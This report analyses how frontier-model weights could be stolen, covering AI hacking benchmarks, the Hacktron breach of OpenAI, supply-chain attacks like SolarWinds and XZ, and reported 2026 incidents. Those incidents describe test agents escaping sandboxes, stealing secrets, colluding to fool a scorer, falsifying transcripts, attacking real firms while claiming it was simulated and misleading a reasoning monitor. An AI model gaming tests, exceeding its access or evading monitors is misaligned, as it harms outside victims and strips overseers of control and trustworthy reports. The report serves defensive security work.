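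GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. The Russian news report *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the network took five months to build. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so these results also apply to attackers who don't face those safeguards. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) concludes that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

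Results are more mixed in tests on real products. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal, such as running commands on a particular system, but no deliberately planted flaw for the model to find. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on the easy challenges, 30 per cent on the medium ones and 39 per cent on the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

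GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One affected a widely used open-source database, including its latest release, and let an attacker with network access run commands on the database server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 per cent on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations. Epoch AI lists scores of 37 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and 29 per cent for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the best models improved a lot between spring and autumn. On shorter exercises in evasion, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, only one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be the most encouraging result for laboratories, because an intruder stealing several terabytes has to stay unnoticed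 until the copying is finished.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular also sees a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both assessments can be right, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened.

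A weight store is probably closer to Irregular's hardened targets than to Zero Energy. It can use defenses that an enterprise network doesn't need, such as hardware that limits how much data leaves, or a second person's approval before anyone touches a particular file. But the systems around the weights, such as staff laptops, login services and code repositories, are much more like an enterprise network. Given the Zero Energy results, a laboratory should assume that an attacker with an unrestricted frontier model could take over those systems, and design the weight store's protections to hold even then.

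### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the company reported that the model had, without human guidance, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and combined several flaws into longer attacks. To reduce the risks of broad access, Anthropic offered the model only to a small group of organisations, which would use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this differential access and notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already marked a notable jump in February.

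Sceptics suspected exaggeration, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and assessed the ability to find vulnerabilities separately from the ability to exploit them.

To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI traced part of the dispute over how the two models compare to an early version of Mythos Preview, which some testers had used and which was close to GPT-5.5. Models had also nearly solved several of the older benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not measure the gap between the best models.

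No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to tell strong models apart, so Epoch AI looked at how many vulnerabilities organisations reported. Reports of serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

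Two other pieces of evidence support that doubt. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than the AI tools the project already used.

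Neither case settles the question. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Several AI scanners had already checked curl, so there may have been few flaws left to find. Much of a laboratory's internal software has had far fewer reviewers than curl. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

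Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This would also help an attacker, because an intruder is better off with one promising flaw and a working exploit than with a thousand unchecked reports, and failed attempts on a monitored network can expose the intruder. In September, GPT-6 Astra found zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. This is better evidence of progress in finding flaws, because Irregular ran both models on the same challenges.

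### The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI used Claude to get into OpenAI's internal systems in less than 72 hours. OpenAI had authorised the attempt through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. The breach became public on 17 September. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the researchers combined a flaw in forum software with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one login for several services.

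*三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account of how a three-person team used Claude to break into OpenAI's internal codebase. On 25 July, the team found a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write an exploit, using a version offered to approved security researchers, but it failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had written a working exploit.

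The researchers obtained login tokens from the forum server, some of which belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on other services. They used one employee's ChatGPT account to reach the company's main internal code repository. They could read some of its files and submitted one proposed code change to prove they had access. They stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data.

OpenAI reviewed the access and found limited reading of private code and repository information, and some code-change operations. Nobody has reported any theft of weights, and people familiar with OpenAI's systems told 吕 that the repository does not contain them.

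Discourse learned of the flaw in its software on 25 July and fixed it that day. If these dates are right, the researchers got in after the fix was made, so OpenAI's forum may still have been running the old version. OpenAI then restricted what forum logins could reach, cancelled the affected tokens and sessions, and paid Hacktron $6,500. OpenAI later carried out a wider security audit. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that the company at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defence, and that they found and fixed some serious problems.

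The labour in this operation fits RAND's OC2, one capable person working for several weeks. Hacktron had three skilled people working for three days. They found the forum flaw themselves and relied on Claude for the exploit, which supports Epoch AI's finding that new models help most with exploitation. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 also suggests how much one release can matter, although the researchers had had another day to work on the problem.

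The sign-on weakness was a configuration mistake, a kind of problem models are also good at finding. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its cloud research platform for such mistakes, and found several real ones.

The case shows that outsiders can sometimes get at a laboratory's private code, which weakens the laboratory's advantage in searching it for flaws. A hostile intruder with the same access could have copied part of that code and used a model to look for a way further in. The case doesn't show that Hacktron could have taken OpenAI's weights, because the researchers stopped early and didn't test the remaining barriers.

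### Criminals and states

The best-documented attacks are those in Anthropic's threat reports. In August 2025, the company described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same tool against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the group's work, and that people made only a few decisions in each campaign.

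The group got into only a few of its targets. Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its claims. Even so, the case changed how officials wrote about AI-driven attacks. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the *International AI Safety Report* treated them as largely hypothetical in 2025 but recorded semi-autonomous attacks by states in its 2026 edition.

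*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use frameworks built for authorised security testing and run them on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. One such framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The tools do let them attack faster, more persistently and at larger scale, for less money.

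Software makers are repairing flaws at record rates. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, but officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is consistent with the increase in AI-assisted attacks if criminals are mainly using models to exploit old weaknesses faster. They have little reason to use a zero-day against an organisation that left a password exposed. Similarly, when models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer, most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

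These records provide little information about the attackers who pose the greatest threat to stored model weights. An AI company's threat report covers people caught misusing that company's models. A state that runs its own model on its own chips would not appear in one, so the lack of a recorded AI-assisted attack on a weight store is only mildly reassuring. The criminal cases are more useful as a warning about basic mistakes, because an agent can cheaply search for an exposed credential or a forgotten server.

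### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker who downloads a model faces no filters and no risk that a provider will close their account. But GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in ExploitGym's main results, exploited only four of the intended flaws, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. With the standard defences on, GLM-5.1 exploited none. It refused 23 tasks on safety grounds, though an attacker could probably train it not to refuse.

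GLM-5.1 was not far behind closed models from several leading companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven, partly because it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. Two models, however, were well ahead of all the others. An estimate of the lag in months can hide a difference like this, because models can improve a great deal in a few months.

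Bengio and colleagues put the general lag at less than a year. If that holds for hacking, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027, and one as capable as GPT-6 Astra by about September 2027. The lag could be longer for hacking, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend there. But replacing hardware and rebuilding data centres takes years, so a laboratory planning that work now should expect criminals to have such models before it finishes.

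## Models that attacked their own developers' systems in 2026

Less than a week before Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI, models that OpenAI was testing took over part of its research infrastructure. This takeover is the best public evidence of what a laboratory's own model could do to reach the weights. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models under test broke into other organisations' systems. Neither company has reported a theft of weights.

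### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It ran the tests without its usual classifiers because they would have hidden what the models could do. The models escaped their sandbox through flaws in a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

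The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face attack, went furthest on 19 July. That day, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud, which let them start and alter programs on its machines. They also obtained access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, for three sensitive services: one that stores secrets such as passwords and keys, one that controls cloud permissions, and one that builds and tests code. The agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

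The alert that started OpenAI's response came at 12:03 UTC, before most of the damage. The agents read the secrets at 14:43 and took over the underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, an intruder could copy two terabytes of weights at about 100 megabytes a second, which an ordinary data centre connection can carry.

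Stolen keys can also remain usable after the agents that stole them have been stopped. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, was running in a separate test that day. It found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential.

### Why testing continued after two warnings

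Agents had first gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool detected them scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but staff may have expected a hacking test to produce traffic that looked like hacking.

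The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this outage led to the internal investigation that uncovered the compromise. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked use of the flaw and started a rebuilt version. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker.

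OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again through other flaws in the same service. After repairing the known flaw, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of new agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Many of those agents were able to look for another way out and had a reason to, because they could not solve their tasks honestly. Repairing the known flaw was therefore a less reasonable response than it would have been to an outside intruder who had lost access.

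OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. It also concedes that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

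OpenAI has since extended a monitoring system that checks models' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. A new rule for the most serious alerts may be more important. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, OpenAI already had an alert and responders had correctly identified its source, so such a rule might have stopped the test.

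### What OpenAI did with the weights, and what it has not disclosed

On 19 and 20 July, responders stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. They cut off the test environment's outgoing network access and later removed the package service from it. OpenAI also paused some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

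OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. Six days later, it found another checkpoint from that family still in use and shut it down. This oversight matters because a laboratory can't protect copies it has lost track of. OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began re-encrypting them under new keys. It had not reported finishing the re-encryption when it published its technical report in late August.

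OpenAI states that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked, but it does not say whether agents could reach any model's weights, tried to reach them, or copied any. It also does not say whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to a weight store or could decrypt one.

There are at least two possible reasons for the new keys. OpenAI may have feared that agents had seen the old ones, in which case new keys would protect the stored files from anyone who held an old key, but not copies already taken and decrypted. Or OpenAI may have wanted to stop anyone from running a model that had behaved badly. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the prototype as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. OpenAI describes new keys only for this model family, which fits the second explanation better. If it had feared that its keys in general were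 exposed, it would probably have had to replace those for other models too.

Outsiders have not established the extent of the compromise. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour. METR does say that the cluster ran the package service, citing OpenAI's conference talk. The cluster may therefore have held no weights, though its administrator might have been able to reach other systems that did.

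### Barriers that depended on each other

OpenAI's main security lesson is that each protection needs several overlapping controls that work independently, so that an intruder must defeat all of them. RAND's higher security levels also require this, but a company can have several layers of security that are not independent. For example, OpenAI's secrets service held credentials for its monitoring tool, so an intruder who got into the service could threaten both the defences and the monitoring. OpenAI does not report that agents disabled the monitoring tool.

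OpenAI gave the sandboxes no direct internet connection, but it let agents request the software they needed from a package service that could fetch files from outside. Many tests shared that service and the same login. The sandboxes' security therefore depended on a program that OpenAI had not built as a security barrier. Agents also planted altered software in the service under a trusted name, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other program ran it.

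A weight store has supporting services too, such as backups, logging and key management. They often need broad access, and security staff may examine them less closely than the store itself. OpenAI says it is now isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk tests can reach. It also runs high-risk code in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, behind two independent network barriers.

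Another change prevents programs from altering their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's testing infrastructure to the internet. Limits on outgoing data protect weights only if an intruder who controls the machines can't change those limits.

Some of the flaws were zero-days, but on 19 July the agents took over the machine through a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not patched on that machine. Unrelated changes can also make a system vulnerable when it was secure a week earlier. OpenAI therefore plans to have its own models attack its defences continually.

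### What the agents wanted

METR concluded that the models broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that they did it to obtain test solutions. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

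The agents were trying to get passing scores, and the difficulty of the tests contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any model, and that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Many joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help one another.

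METR's investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them, and warned that its summaries might contain errors or be too charitable. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case METR found was a small, obvious test. The finding on motive is still well supported because the agents discussed their plans at length in tens of thousands of messages.

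However, METR's evidence comes almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, so it does not cover the agents that took over the cluster on 19 July. OpenAI attributes those agents' actions to the tests too. Its timeline supports this, showing that an agent solved a test challenge late in that day's intrusion.

Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that any agent looked for weights. Although the agents were only trying to pass a test, they collected hundreds of secrets, most of which probably had nothing to do with it. If some had concluded that a copy of a grading model would help them pass, they would have had a reason to steal its weights even if they weren't trying to escape or survive.

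### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases on 30 July. Anthropic disclosed the fourth on 9 September, after finding a set of transcripts that its search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

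| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
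| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually accepted that the company was real and stopped |

All four incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out of a sandbox. They also did not attack Anthropic, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. Anthropic fairly says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, but this also means that the incidents did not test the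 defences around its weights.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they met was part of the exercise. It withdrew that view in September, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

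This revised reading rests partly on experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it in the same way, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

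Newer models behaved better in simulations, but not well enough to rely on. In 150 runs of a scenario based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates may overstate the danger, because the simulations provoked bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded the situation was not real.

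Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model. A model's restraint depends partly on whether its training happened to reward cheating, so the next model may be less restrained. This weakens Anthropic's judgement in April that Mythos Preview's disposition was a better protection against the model stealing its own weights than the company's security measures were.

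Mythos 5's reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor, a Claude model, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50 per cent when those claims were removed. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a plan early, as OpenAI hopes, but it also exposes the monitor to the model's justifications for its actions. Some alarms on a weight store should therefore respond only to actions, such as an unusually large transfer of data.

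### Keeping tests away from the weights

Reduced safeguards made these incidents more likely. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but laboratories have to test models without some safeguards to learn what they can do. They run these tests when a model is new and its behaviour is least understood, and the security of the weights has to depend on containment during the tests.

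The simplest precaution is to run tests of hacking ability on systems that share no credentials, key services or administrators with the systems that store weights. This separation would limit the damage even if agents took over the whole test environment, and the laboratory would not have to guess the agents' goals.

Some of Anthropic's recent changes work regardless of an attacker's motive. Since April, it has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But the company admits that this effort overlooked its tests, where it had largely relied on a single barrier.

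OpenAI expects hostile groups to deliberately use teams of agents like these. Such a group could have its agents target model weights from the start, but it would first need a way into the developer's systems. Hacktron found a way into a different part of OpenAI's systems.

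## Intrusions through trusted software suppliers

In a supply-chain intrusion, the attacker corrupts something the target trusts, and the target's own staff or machines then bring it inside and run it. Hacktron's researchers and OpenAI's own agents, by contrast, had to find a way past a boundary themselves.

### What a training cluster trusts

Every laboratory uses some outside software to train its models. Guo and Tomlinson, in their draft for NIST, describe the layers of this software in an AI data centre. Drivers and low-level tools, such as Nvidia's CUDA, let programs use the chips. PyTorch and TensorFlow supply ready-made parts of neural networks, and other libraries spread the training across thousands of chips. Schedulers such as Kubernetes assign jobs to machines.

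Much of this software comes as packages, and most packages need others, called dependencies, to work. Installing one package can bring in dozens more, written by people the laboratory has never heard of. Engineers often bundle a program and its dependencies into a container image, which they can copy to many machines, along with any corrupted package it contains. Build tools turn the source code people write into the program a machine runs, so a corrupted build tool can corrupt everything made with it.

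Firmware, the software built into hardware components, is harder to inspect than other software because it runs beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can remain after the operating system is reinstalled and even after the disk is replaced. Each server has a small management processor that lets administrators restart the machine remotely, change how it starts and update its firmware, so an attacker who controls that processor may also control the server.

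A compromised component can pass each security check as legitimate software. The firewall lets it in because a staff member requested it, the signature check accepts it because the real supplier signed it, and the list of permitted software already includes the product. Once it runs, it usually has the same access as the program that loads it, so a library inside a training job can read the weights that the job reads. Dividing the network into zones or adding layers of security helps less if the zones or layers all rely on the same library.

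### SolarWinds: an infected build

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which administrators use to monitor and manage networks. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that hackers breached the company's network as early as January 2019, and that the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. How they got in is still unclear. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* rules out a known, unpatched flaw and suggests a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing or a trick such as a phishing email.

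The intruders had access for at least nine months before October 2019, when they added harmless code to Orion to test whether it would reach the finished product. For the real attack, they put a tool on the server that builds Orion instead of changing the stored source code. CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation, explains in *SUNSPOT* that the tool waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor (a hidden way in), and then restored the original. A developer who read the stored code would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the infected updates as its own and released them between March and June 2020.

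Up to 18,000 customers downloaded those updates, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. Some customers never installed the updates, and others ran them on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. The intruders ignored most of the rest. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued that January with the FBI and two intelligence agencies, identified fewer than ten US government agencies that the intruders had entered. An attacker who wanted model weights could be even more selective.

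The backdoor was in customers' networks for about nine months before FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, identified it. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes the discovery. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not registered the second phone.

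About 100 people then worked on the investigation. They followed almost every other lead before they took Orion apart, because it was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion", as Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee. The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. The investigators faced more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor runs. FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and the next day published ways to detect it.

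The US Department of Justice had seen a sign of the attack six months earlier. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a Wired investigation, which reported that in late May 2020 the department noticed a server running a trial version of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar outside system. The department did not realise what it had found. The intruders were also hard to detect once inside because they first stole login keys and then used the network as employees did.

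Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his company believed at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the attack. RAND also assumes a staff of 1,000 for its strongest attacker class, OC5. Microsoft based its estimate on the engineering it had seen, and a model can now do much of that work. A model could study the product's code, write the backdoor and pick out the valuable targets among thousands of infected customers.

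Staying unnoticed for almost two years would be harder to automate. The intruders added several safeguards to keep their tool from breaking builds, because a failed build would have led developers to inspect the server. Irregular also found almost no improvement in GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade detection.

Defenders could gain more from models here. Few companies can put 100 investigators on one intrusion, but a model can routinely take apart every update and compare it with the previous version. FireEye took apart an update only as a last resort. A model could also follow up every odd connection or newly registered phone, as FireEye did and the Justice Department failed to do. It might still miss a backdoor written to resemble the surrounding code.

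### XZ Utils: a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools found on most Linux systems. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. During 2022, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. These accounts were probably part of the same operation. Tan became a maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases. The first release with a backdoor came out in February 2024, more than two years after Tan's first contribution. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

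The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard way for administrators to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH, the usual SSH server program, doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian and some other versions of Linux had modified it to work with systemd, the software that starts a machine's services. Systemd's library loaded XZ's, which brought the backdoor into the SSH server. Using a private key, the attacker could have run commands without an account on affected servers, including any that handled unencrypted weights.

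Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by luck while running Debian's development version, which gets new software early. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that SSH logins were using a lot of processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual, and that a tool for finding memory errors was giving warnings. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to the XZ project itself. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first infected release and before most Linux users had received it.

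One part of the backdoor was in the release archives, the bundles that Linux distributions download and build from, but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally review changes. SolarWinds had the same weakness in a different place. In both cases, the code that people could review differed slightly from the code that went into the finished program.

The operation took real technical skill and, even rarer, the patience to do two years of competent, routine work with no guarantee that Collin would ever hand over control. Models could greatly reduce the human effort this takes. An attacker could have agents write useful changes and polite emails for many projects at once, under many names, and wait for one of them to gain a maintainer's trust. Agents could also write the complaints from supposedly frustrated users. The attacker could then fail hundreds of times, with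 little effort, for each backdoor placed in a common component.

Models could also help an overworked maintainer review changes and answer users, which would reduce the pressure that Tan exploited. Comparing a release archive with its repository is tedious for people but easy to automate. An agent could also investigate every unexplained half-second delay. But Freund recognised that the delay was strange because he knew his systems well, so an agent would need good records of how each system normally behaves.

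### Package registries

Attacks on package registries, the public sites from which developers download packages, can be much quicker. PyPI is the main registry for Python, the language used for most AI software. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch that used a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch's test releases needed a package with that name from the project's own server. The attacker uploaded the malicious one to PyPI, and installation tools downloaded it instead. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

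A more serious compromise in March 2026 affected LiteLLM, a popular Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. The machines that run it therefore often hold valuable access keys. Attackers used PyPI to publish two infected versions that collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets. They had obtained the project's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically.

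Luck again helped to expose the attack. A mistake in the malicious code made it keep starting copies of itself until a developer's computer ran out of memory, and he investigated. Without the mistake, the code might have gone unnoticed for much longer. PyPI blocked the infected versions within hours.

Stolen credentials can also spread an attack from one project to the next. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It stole publishing credentials from developers' machines and used them to release infected versions of those developers' other packages.

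One valid publishing credential can be enough for these attacks, and agents are good at searching for exposed credentials. The attacker doesn't need the long preparation of the XZ operation or the thousand engineers behind the SolarWinds attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test. A registry could have models inspect each new version before releasing it, but an attacker with a similar model could keep revising the package until it passed.

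### Which defences would have worked

The simplest defence is a digital signature, which lets a customer confirm that a file came from its supplier and has not changed since. Signatures would not have stopped any of these three attacks, because the attackers had already got inside the supplier's release process. Reproducible builds go further by letting an outsider check that the published program comes from the published source code. Anyone who builds that code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program.

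A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code went into a program, which system built it and how. Customers can refuse software that has no such record or was built by the wrong system. The table shows how these and several other defences apply to the three main cases.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures or publishing credentials | No, the company signed the infected update | No, a real maintainer made the release | No, the attackers had valid credentials |
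| Independent rebuild and comparison | Yes, on an uninfected system | Yes, if it started from the repository | Yes, if it started from the repository |
| Provenance record | Only if the infected server could not write it | Yes, if users required a build from the repository | Yes, if users required a build from the repository |
| Fewer dependencies | Only for customers without Orion | Yes, where SSH did not load XZ | Yes, where users could do without it |
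| Internal mirror that delays new versions | No, the backdoor stayed hidden for months | Yes, with a delay of more than five weeks | Yes, with a delay of a day or two |
| No outgoing internet connection | Yes | Not reliably, since the attacker connects inwards | Largely, since stolen secrets could not get out |

SolarWinds has since adopted a version of independent rebuilding. It builds its software in three separate environments, each with different login credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would now have to corrupt all three in the same way. Customers cannot easily repeat this check because they do not have Orion's source code. Much of the software and firmware that chip makers supply is also closed, so a laboratory would have to negotiate for access to the source code or rely on the supplier's own checks.

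Rebuilding also can't expose malicious code in the source. If Tan had hidden the whole backdoor in the XZ repository, every independent rebuild would have reproduced it. To find it, someone would have had to read the code and understand what it did. A model's ability to find flaws could help most with this task.

A provenance record is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it. If SolarWinds' infected server had written its own record, the record would have named the right source code and build system but still been misleading. A separate, better-protected system has to observe the build and sign the record, and it must be able to check that the files being compiled match the stored ones.

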